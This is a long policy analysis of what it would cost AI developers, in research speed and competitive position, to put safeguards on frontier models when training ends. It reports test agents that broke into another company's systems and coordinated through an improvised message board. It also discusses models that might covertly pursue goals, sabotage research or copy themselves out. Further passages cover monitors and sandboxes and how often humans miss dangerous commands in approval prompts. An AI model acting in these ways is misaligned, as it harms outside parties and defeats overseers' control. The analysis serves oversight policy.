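# What it costs to safeguard AI models from the end of training: research speed and competition

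## What the proposal asks for and what counts as a cost

A frontier AI model is one at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Its developer, the company that builds it, normally safeguards it by testing for dangerous abilities, training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its activity with software, and securing the files that hold it. Most rules for such models, whether written by governments or by developers, take effect when the model is released to customers. By then the developer's own staff may have spent months using it to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. One proposal for closing that gap is an end-of-training trigger, a rule that a model's safeguards must be in place when its training ends. The main objection is that this would slow the research on which a developer's competitive position depends. The strength of that objection depends on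 what the trigger covers and what counts as a cost.

### From pretraining to release

A developer first pretrains a model by adjusting its weights, a huge number of numerical settings, until the model predicts a vast body of text well. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks such as repairing a program, and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. Along the way, the developer saves copies called checkpoints, which engineers can test, compare or put to work. The company then begins internal deployment, using the model for its own coding, research or other work. This includes dogfooding, in which staff use their own unreleased product every day, partly to find its faults. Finally, the developer releases the model, sometimes after a brief preview. According to Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026), a small group of customers tries a new Claude model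 days before everyone else.

In practice the stages overlap. For example, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes a statement by the US developer Anthropic that its model Claude Mythos Preview was in wide internal use during the later stages of its development. Outsiders got a full account only on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a document setting out a model's test results and risks. Anthropic still declined to release the model to the public. It gave access to selected technology partners so that defenders could prepare for the model's skill at cyberattacks, according to CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*. In June it released a public model of the same tier, Claude Fable 5, with a covert limit on its use for AI research. Anthropic withdrew the limit after complaints, according to *Anthropic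 walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

Staff, partners and the public can therefore use different versions of a model, and staff usually face the fewest restrictions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, which developers use in research because refusals get in the way. An internal model may also read private code, change experimental code and start training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do.

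Parts of developers' own policies apply before release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment, and conditions for halting development as well as deployment. But the usual threshold for requiring safeguards is deployment. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, according to the overview *All the lab's AI safety plans*, high-risk models need sufficient safeguards before the company deploys them, and development pauses only for critical-risk models. California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, comes somewhat closer to the proposal's trigger. It requires developers to review their mitigations when they decide to deploy a model or to "use it extensively internally", as quoted in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. The law does not define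 "extensively", as Kwon and Casper note, and it sets no minimum standard for the mitigations.

An end-of-training trigger would bring forward some or all of four safeguards:

- usage rules, which limit who may use the new model internally, for what, and with which tools and permissions;
- monitoring of what the model does;
- an evaluation gate, a set of tests and a sign-off that the model must pass before it moves to the next stage of use;
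- a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which nobody may use the model for capability research, meaning research to make future models more capable.

Proposals differ in how much of this they include. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for laws on risk assessment, testing and limits on the speed of AI self-improvement. Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive, has adopted one part on its own. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on later ones, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

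### Dating the end of training

A rule that takes effect at the end of training needs a date for that end, and often there is no obvious one. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally before it had finished developing the model, so a rule triggered by the final checkpoint would have missed that use. Training also resumes after it has nominally stopped. Kwon and Casper point out that public models come in discrete releases because customers need stable versions. But a developer can keep fine-tuning an internal model on its own data, connect it to other systems and split it into variants, with no natural moment for reassessment.

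The same rule can be a light or heavy burden depending on when the clock starts. If it starts only when the developer declares a checkpoint final, the developer can keep a little reinforcement learning running and use near-final copies as it likes, so the rule adds almost no burden but also provides almost no protection. If every further round of training instead restarts a 14-day wait for the whole model, a developer that updates monthly would lock its capability researchers out for nearly half of each month. Giving each checkpoint its own clock avoids both problems because researchers always have a recent copy to work with but stay at least two weeks behind the newest one.

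Another approach ties the date to how much the model has changed. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for reassessment when capabilities change materially, but Kwon and Casper observe that the provider decides what counts as material. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting benchmark scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They proposed this schedule for disclosure, but it would also work for repeating tests. An estimate of the trigger's cost is hard to interpret without knowing which of these dates it assumes.

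### Why anyone wants safeguards before release

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), the nonprofit evaluator METR argued that testing before sale suits products like cars and toys, which mainly endanger the buyer, but is not enough for powerful AI models. An unreleased model can harm outsiders if thieves steal its weights, employees misuse it, or an AI agent with unintended goals sabotages research or copies itself out of the company. The risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist, even if the company stops using the model internally. METR asked at minimum for dangerous-capability tests before "widespread internal usage", a looser deadline than the end of training, and wanted the usual pre-release tests to continue.

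In April 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that customers and reputation push a developer to make a released model safe, and that these pressures are weaker for a model only staff can see. Since safeguards often reduce what a model can do, pressure inside the company may favor weaker safeguards. Without systematic testing beforehand, a developer tends to discover faults through its own staff's use of the model, after something has failed. The most serious case is a model that covertly pursues its own goals while helping to build its successors. Stix and colleagues therefore recommended testing for such behavior before internal use, tiered access based on need, and two bodies to oversee internal deployment. They acknowledged that their account of internal practice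 was partly speculative because they lacked outside evidence. Some arrived in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models under test, one of them unreleased, had broken into another company's database.

### Two views of the price

Those who expect safeguards to slow research substantially point to how much of a developer's work now relies on its newest models. Transformer reports Anthropic's statement that Claude writes over 80% of its internal code, and OpenAI's that the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code rose a hundredfold in six months. Restricting the newest model would therefore slow nearly all of a developer's work. Because each result determines the next experiment, short waits for permission would also recur many times a day and add up. Tighter permissions have other drawbacks. Stix and colleagues accept that a model with more access and fewer restrictions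 may manage harder tasks and give its owner a significant advantage, and that human review may not keep up with the volume of code that models write. Withholding a model from staff also prevents them from finding its faults. These losses may compound, because giving researchers a model late delays the better model it would have helped them build.

Much of this is inferred from developers' incentives. Developers prize unrestricted models, which shows that they lose something when models are restricted, but not how much. The closest thing to direct testimony is from an OpenAI employee, who said that withdrawing one of the company's models for further testing came "at expense to internal acceleration", but gave no figure.

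The opposite view is that developers have to do most safeguard work anyway, and that researchers can carry on while others do it. Engineers can write monitoring software and access rules before a model exists, since both apply to the systems it will run on. Testers can start on checkpoints. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at multiple stages of development, and their findings led to changes in its defenses. Running a test earlier adds little work if the developer must run it before release anyway. Meanwhile, the previous model stays available, and if the wait applies only to capability research, the developer can still use the new model for security work and debugging.

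The evidence on this side is thin too. Charnock and colleagues judge that regular benchmark reporting is unlikely to be too burdensome, because developers already publish such scores at release. But a few scores are far less than a full gate, and they concede that more complex tests are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computing. Tests on an early checkpoint can also miss an ability that appears late in training, so some testing has to wait for the finished model.

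Both sides could be right about different developers. The proposal would set a developer back a lot if its new model speeds up research far more than the previous one did and the tests can't begin until training ends, but only a little if the improvement is modest and the tests are mostly done by the end of training.

### Four kinds of cost

People disagree about the cost partly because they count different things, and Anthropic's announcements of 30 November 2026 include examples of each. The company postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which is a calendar delay. Its 14-day rule lowers productivity because researchers go without the newest model for a time. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is also using staff time and computing for safety, by moving more than 100 employees to safety projects,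 after dozens of earlier transfers, and setting up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei called the six weeks substantial because leading US developers are often only a few months apart, so his concern is lost position, meaning a smaller lead over rivals.

Lost productivity is the easiest of these to overstate, because the right comparison is with the previous model and not with having no AI at all. Let *s*ₙ be the research speed-up (how many times faster a developer's models improve with AI help than without it) under the new model, and *s*ₒ the speed-up under the old one. If a restriction lasts *W* days and affects a share *f* of the research, the loss, in days of work at the new speed, is roughly

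*W* × *f* × (1 − *s*ₒ/*s*ₙ).

In an invented example, the new model speeds up research by a factor of 2, the old model by a factor of 1.6, and a 14-day wait affects all research. The loss is 2.8 days. Ignoring the old model, by setting *s*ₒ to 1, would give 7 days.

The four costs also overlap, so adding them together counts some losses twice. Lost position is mostly the same loss as calendar delay and lost productivity, measured relative to rivals. Moving 100 engineers off capability research adds little to the salary bill, but the developer loses the research they would have done, which may already be counted as a delay.

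Each kind of cost has a part that a developer pays once and a part that returns:

| Cost | Unit | Paid once | Paid repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar delay | Days or weeks before a milestone | A postponement while the developer builds missing safeguards | A test period or wait after each training run |
| Lost productivity | Days of research progress | Staff adjusting to new rules and tools | Work on an older or restricted model after each training run |
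| Computing and staff time | Chip-hours, people | Building secure clusters, monitors and tests | Running monitors, reviewing alerts, repeating tests |
| Lost position | Months of lead | One postponement that rivals do not share | A gap that narrows with every model |

Anthropic says that it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Much of that is a backlog it will not have to clear again, although new code will bring new faults. The 14-day wait applies to every model that advances the frontier, and Amodei has said that it may grow longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Two such models a year would mean 28 days of waiting and four would mean 56, so a developer that trains new models faster waits longer in total. Monitoring of internal use also continues after release. Charnock and colleagues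 count models on public sale as internally deployed because staff go on using them for sensitive work. An estimate will look too high if it assigns the whole set-up cost to the first model, and too low if it leaves out the running costs.

### Delays to internal use and delays to release

Delaying or withholding a model's public release need not slow research, because the developer's own researchers can still use the model. News reports often treat any pause as a slowdown. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model, apparently more powerful than Mythos, that Anthropic did not plan to release, and reports that the company was not slowing development broadly. A safeguard that starts at release would never apply to such a model.

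A developer that holds back a release loses revenue and customers' reports of faults, and over time the lost revenue may leave it with less computing power for research. Holding back can also help its competitive position. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep their best systems off the market partly so that competitors cannot use them.

A delay to internal use, by contrast, slows research immediately, but customers may never notice it. According to Stix and colleagues, GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. If internal use had started two weeks later, with testing under way in the meantime, the release date might not have changed.

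The November measures therefore differ greatly in their relevance to the trigger. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports a pause in general release, which affects customers and revenue. The six-week postponement of pretraining slows Anthropic's next model, but it results from requiring better safeguards before training starts, which the end-of-training trigger does not do. Only the 14-day wait and the delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model, which CNA also reported, are delays of the kind the trigger would impose.

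## Measuring the research speed that is at stake

When a new model is off limits, the developer's loss depends on how much faster its research would go with that model than with the previous one. Public evidence on this is indirect, because developers publish benchmark scores, code counts and staff polls, none of which directly measures how much research speeds up. The closest outside estimate covers only Anthropic and comes from METR, an evaluator that asked in 2025 for models to be tested before widespread internal use.

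### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is based on work at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff interviewed some 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores (including those of unreleased models), training compute, headcount and code output. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

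The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That figure depends on the data and method used. Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with its model Haiku 5.5, was 1.7; METR got a higher number by adding models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

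METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with a clear right answer, about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Not everyone on the team agreed, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR says its estimate could be too high because the index favors tasks that are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. It could also be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' effect on real work.

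The estimate of how much of this acceleration is due to AI is less certain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of it today, and that other causes played a large part in late 2025.

A research speed-up compares progress with AI help to progress without it, so these numbers need converting. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI supplies 80% of the increase, the pace without that AI would be about 1.2 times the old one, and AI multiplies it by about 1.6. The ends of METR's wider range, 1.3 and 3, give speed-ups of about 1.2 and 2.1. All three results are somewhat low, because Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period. A speed-up of 2, a round number used for worked examples, is therefore possible for Anthropic in late 2026 but on the high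 side of the evidence.

Readers can check little of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on that material, which they did. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, says that METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and that the cuts included its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but wrote that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR says that the public has to rely on its judgement far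 more than is ideal.

Anthropic's own statements show how much a small difference in measured research speed can matter. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

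A developer has reasons both to understate and to overstate how much AI speeds up its research. A high estimate can cross a safety threshold, but it also makes the research lost to any restriction look larger. Anyone judging a developer's estimate of how much safeguards slow research should check that it uses the same speed-up as the developer's risk reports.

### Why staff polls give much larger numbers

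Anthropic's employees report gains several times larger than METR's estimate. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a gain in one person's work is not the same as a gain in the company's pace.

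METR's distrust of self-reports goes back to a trial it ran in early 2025, in which experienced open-source programmers took 20% longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools but greatly overestimated how much the tools helped. That result is too old to describe current models, and METR has not managed to replace it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that many programmers refused to join a second trial because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. Timing also became unreliable once people ran several AI agents at once.

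Survey answers also differ depending on whether the question is about speed or value. When METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools in the spring, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured gains, gave the lowest answers on value. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

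Even accurate answers from employees would not measure the company's pace, because AI does not speed up every step of research. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI speeds up half of the work of making a better model, while the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before. If one model makes the first half 6 times faster, the whole job takes 58% of its original time, and the company's pace is 1.71 times what it was without AI. If the next model makes that half 12 times faster, the job takes 54% of its original time, and the pace is 1.85 times what it was without AI. Employees would be right to report that their productivity had doubled between the two models, but the company's pace would have risen by only 8%.

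Counts of code need a similar conversion. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, notes that coding is only part of a researcher's job. Using standard economic models, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. This assumes that the new code is as good as the old code and no more verbose. He presents the result as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

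The best-documented case of output growing faster than the rest of a company's work can keep up with comes from outside the AI labs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a package of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to approve. The company placed no limits on AI use, so the researchers regard it as an unusually favorable case.

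He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to programmers whose use did not change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a programmer adopted the tools and kept rising with practice. The company approached its target only in the tenth month, and the gain was about 1.5 times under the strictest statistical controls. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Automated review overtook human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. The share of changes that engineers later undid or fixed stayed flat, so the extra code was not obviously worse, though fewer people had read it closely.

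*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in public code from 224 AI organizations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such traces. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted pull requests and to 46% for the rest.

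When review can't keep up, a developer can let code wait, so that a faster model adds little to its pace, or review less and gain more from the model. How much research speed a developer loses by withholding a model therefore depends partly on how carefully it checks the model's work. A company that stopped reviewing AI-written code altogether would measure a bigger speed-up, and so a bigger loss from any safeguard.

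### Evidence that the effect is smaller

Some researchers doubt that AI's help with AI research is as strong as these numbers suggest, or that it will grow as quickly as the developers expect. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when such help becomes self-sustaining, so that progress keeps accelerating without additional people or chips. In their model, more research effort produces better algorithms, better algorithms produce more capable AI models, and more capable AI models add to research effort. Each of these three links has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. The first elasticity also has to reflect that new ideas tend to get harder to find. Acceleration sustains itself only if the three elasticities multiply to more than 1.

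Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop passes this threshold if each additional point on the Epoch index, their measure of capability, raises research productivity by at least 15%. Based on the gains that AI engineers report, they roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents arrived. They add that this figure has been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

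This paper appeared in September, before METR's study. The two are compatible, because a company's pace can double without that speedup causing further speedups. The 9% is also based on engineers' self-reports, so if they exaggerate, the true figure is lower.

The disagreement over bottlenecks is sharper. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If experiments take most of the chips, a model that designs them faster may only leave more of them waiting to run. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But its view changed several times during the study, it is not confident in the conclusion, and the supporting analysis is among the parts Anthropic cut.

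Another objection is that Anthropic's faster progress had ordinary causes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* attributes much of it to Anthropic catching up with the leaders. It also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, which leaves AI's contribution uncertain. METR's finding on training compute does not fully answer this objection, because a company can also spend more on staff and experiments.

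Naam's main argument rests on how models perform on real tasks. In September OpenAI published data on how often its models complete its researchers' work, sorted by how long the tasks take people. It updated the data in November, and Google has released a similar chart. At Google, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about nine minutes. At OpenAI the figure is about 16 minutes, after Naam raised it to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations implied.

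If a new model is only slightly better than the last at real work, a developer loses little by using the older one for two weeks. But Naam's data measure how models perform without help, while Anthropic's employees told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people. A researcher who checks results as they come can gain a lot from an assistant that often fails when left alone for an hour. The data also come from Google and OpenAI. Naam complains that Anthropic has published nothing as detailed, so outsiders cannot compare its index scores with its models' performance on real tasks.

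### What it costs to withhold the newest model

Even if the company-wide speed-up were known, the research time lost to a wait would still depend on how much the speed-up increases from one model to the next. Under the formula given earlier, a wait of *W* days that covers all research loses *W* × (1 − *s*ₒ/*s*ₙ) days, where *s*ₒ and *s*ₙ are the speed-ups with the old and the new model. The table applies this formula to a 14-day wait, assuming a speed-up of 2 for the new model.

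| What researchers use during the wait | Assumed pace (1 = no AI) | Progress lost |
|---|---|---|
| The previous model | 1.8 | 1.4 days |
| No AI at all | 1 | 7 days |
| Nothing, because research stops | 0 | 14 days |

Counting a two-week wait as two lost weeks assumes the last row. The first row fits a rule under which researchers keep the previous model, but its assumed pace of 1.8 needs support. Scores on a capability index offer one check. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post about the company's August report, thezvi notes that an internal model called Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on AECI, or about a month of progress. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 9% more research productivity per point implies that research goes about 1.14 times as fast with Model 2 as with Mythos 5, so a 14-day wait loses 1.7 days of research. At their threshold of 15%, it loses 2.6 days. AECI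 and the Epoch index are not identical, and thezvi suspects that the score understates Model 2, so the true loss may be larger.

The dates when models finished training provide another check. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed training on Models 2, 3 and 4 in July, August–September and September–October, respectively. Suppose that AI's help raised the company's research pace steadily from 1 to 2 over the year to October 2026. If two models were completed two months apart, research would then be 1.12 times as fast with the newer one, and a 14-day wait to use it would set research back by 1.5 days. If they were one month apart, the setback would be 0.8 days. If instead most of the gain came early in the year, recent models added less, and if it came late, they added more.

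The staff polls give a much higher figure. In the polls, individual productivity rises from 6 to 12, so the old level is half the new one and the wait would set research back 7 days. But this assumes that the company's pace rises as much as individual productivity does. In the invented example where AI speeds up only half of the work, the same rise implies a loss of one day.

For an ordinary step between models, a two-week wait probably sets Anthropic back by one to three days of progress. The checks are rough, and they are not independent, because both the 9% figure and the polls rely on self-reports. They also apply to a company that trains a new model every month or two. A developer with longer gaps between models would lose more on each, because its previous model would be further behind.

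### What the formula leaves out

According to thezvi, Anthropic described the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as much larger than the one from Mythos 5 to Model 2. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd writes that Anthropic's researchers reported a median productivity gain of 2 times with Opus 4.6 in February, and an average gain of 4 times with Mythos. Todd doubts the absolute size of these gains. Taken at face value, they imply that a two-week wait for Mythos Preview would have delayed research by 7 days. Whatever the exact figure, a fixed wait slows research only a little for most models and several times more for the occasional big advance. The big advances are also the models whose behavior the developer's testers can least predict from earlier ones.

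A late model delays the next one, but the delay, measured in days, doesn't compound from one generation to the next. If a wait puts all of a developer's later work back by 1.5 days, the developer reaches each later milestone 1.5 days late, and five such waits put it back by 7.5 days. If the developer's supply of chips is growing, it can make up some of the lost time, because the same amount of missed work takes less time to do later.

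A fixed delay of 1.5 days can leave a developer further and further behind the capability it would otherwise have had, because 1.5 days of work produces more when progress is faster. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, this gap widens once AI research passes a threshold. Before then, progress slows unless the developer keeps adding people and chips, so the same delay causes a smaller and smaller gap. Anyone who claims that the effects of short delays compound is therefore claiming that AI research has already passed the threshold, which they estimate is still in the future.

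He and colleagues found that most of the gain from AI tools came with months of use, not on the first day. If the same holds for new models, researchers would have gotten less than the full benefit in the two weeks they miss, so the immediate loss is smaller than the formula gives. But they would also start learning two weeks later, which brings the total loss back to the formula's figure unless they can learn how the model behaves through uses the rule still allows.

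The formula also leaves out the delay caused by finding faults late. Dogfooding reveals problems that tests miss, and a developer that finds them two weeks later may have to fix them while customers wait. There is no public estimate of this delay. It should be small if only capability research has to wait, because security staff and other engineers would be using the model from the start. It would be larger for faults that appear only in research, such as starting training runs incorrectly or misreporting experimental results.

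## Usage rules and monitoring: little delay, a continuing overhead

A developer can give staff a new model on the first day, limit what they may do with it, and monitor what it does. A two-week wait would probably lose Anthropic one to three days of progress, and this approach avoids most of that loss. The overhead from rules and monitoring comes in smaller amounts, but it lasts as long as staff use the model, and it falls on different people.

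| Safeguard | Main cost | Who bears it | Does it grow with use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for a small group first | Other staff keep the older model for a while | Researchers outside the group | No, but it returns with each new model |
| Limits on tools and internet access | Some tasks go slower or stop | Researchers whose work needs the missing tool | Yes, with the number of such tasks |
| Human approval of risky actions | Attention, and agents that stand idle | Whoever is running the agent | Yes, with the number of actions |
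| Sandboxes (isolated computing environments) | Set-up and upkeep | Infrastructure engineers | Mostly with the number of new tools |
| Logging | Storing and protecting records | Security staff | Yes, with the volume of activity |
| Live monitoring | Extra computing, and staff to answer alerts | The research computing budget and on-call staff | Yes, roughly in proportion |

Logging probably adds the least overhead of these, since saving text takes far less computing than generating it. Keeping the logs secure is harder, because records of a model's reasoning and tool use can contain private code and credentials. IT Brief UK raises this concern about OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents. Developers also need logs to test their other safeguards, because they can replay an old incident to check whether a new monitor would have caught it.

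### Small groups first, and limits on tools

When a new model goes first to a small group, everyone else keeps working with the previous one, so the formula for a wait applies, with *f* as the share of research done outside the group. Suppose a team doing 40% of the research gets the model a week before everyone else, and research goes 2 times as fast with the new model and 1.8 times as fast with the old one. The loss is 7 × 0.6 × (1 − 1.8/2), or about 0.4 days.

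A developer can reduce the loss by first giving access to the people who gain most from the model. These are probably its capability researchers, but a model with hidden goals could also do the most damage to later models through them. Starting with security staff is safer, though the loss is a little larger. Either way, a small group finds fewer faults than the whole company would.

The overhead from limits on tools is harder to estimate because they affect some work heavily and other work not at all. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack skill, the top level in its framework. It began to restrict network and tool access for its more capable models inside the company.

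OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides the safeguards by stage. Sandboxes contain models during research, while alignment tests (checks that a model behaves as its developer intends) and close monitoring matter more once staff use the models. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, this means OpenAI trains frontier models in environments with no live internet, but employees can later give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet, Slack, the company's code and other internal systems.

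That division puts the strictest rule where it hinders work least. A model that is learning to repair programs needs only the files in front of it. The rule becomes a real hindrance when the task depends on the internet, such as learning to use websites, checking the latest papers or testing code against an online service. A developer can copy much of this material onto its own servers, which replaces a lasting hindrance with the work of setting up and maintaining the copies. The copies go out of date, though, and any server that many agents can reach is a possible weak point. In OpenAI's July incident, agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They coordinated through a message board they had improvised in Artifactory, a tool that manages software packages, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*.

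OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) provides the best evidence that isolation can delay research. The company first paused frontier-model inference (running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights) in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. A significant number of Astra workloads were still paused when OpenAI published its account on 18 August. It wrote that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

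OpenAI's statement does not separate the work of rebuilding environments that researchers were already using from the overhead of working inside them afterwards, and only the overhead continues. A developer that builds the isolated environments before a model finishes training should avoid most of the delay, but it would still have to pay for the engineering.

### Are approval steps expensive, or do people ignore them?

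The simplest way to keep an agent from doing something harmful is to make it ask permission first. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long did this by default before running most commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of the prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

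Users approve most commands, perhaps because most are harmless. But they rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do push back when a decision seems worth their attention. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks bypassed, and nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that automatically approve some commands. Most of these rules are so broad that an agent could run almost anything.

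Anthropic then tested how much protection the prompts give. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and partway through each session it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, which replaces the human check with a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe), blocked 89% of the same commands.

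The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing at stake, so a developer's own engineers might do better. Anthropic also sells the product that won the comparison. Still, such biases could explain much of the gap between 13.6% and 89% without closing it, and the decline over a session is what one would expect from tired people.

Approval prompts either take a lot of time or do little for safety. In an invented example, an engineer who gets 200 prompts a day and spends 30 seconds on each loses 100 minutes. An engineer who clicks through each one in two seconds loses under seven minutes but hardly reads them. People who say approval steps take little time probably have the faster engineer in mind, but relying on the steps for safety assumes that engineers read the prompts.

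Sandboxes reduce the number of decisions a person has to make. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one in which the operating system lets an agent change files only in its working folder. All the agent's network traffic goes through a separate program that connects only to approved sites. The sandbox needs both limits, because with open network access the agent could send out passwords it had read, and with open access to files it could break out of the sandbox and reach the network. The agent runs commands within these limits without asking, and a person decides only when it tries to go beyond them.

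Anthropic reports that this cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. In the example, 200 prompts would become 32, and reading them all carefully would take 16 minutes a day. The 84% is a reduction in prompts, not in time spent, but it suggests that a developer has time for real human review if it first removes the decisions that do not need it.

Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because engineers have to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. Anthropic also notes in its documentation that any sandbox with some network access can still leak data the agent can read, and that an agent with permission to edit a project can still damage its code.

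Auto mode lets through actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project, which engineers can easily undo. A fast classifier screens everything else, and a slower check, in which the model reasons step by step, runs only on the actions the classifier flags. According to Anthropic, this takes a small number of extra tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) for each action, and the company has stopped charging most subscribers for them.

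Among business customers that adopted auto mode, its users ship about 25% more pull requests. If auto mode caused all of that difference, approving every action by hand would reduce a programmer's output by a fifth. The true effect is probably smaller, since early adopters are likely to be heavy users already. The figure is better read as an upper bound on how much manual approval reduces output in ordinary coding, and pull request counts are a poor guide to research progress.

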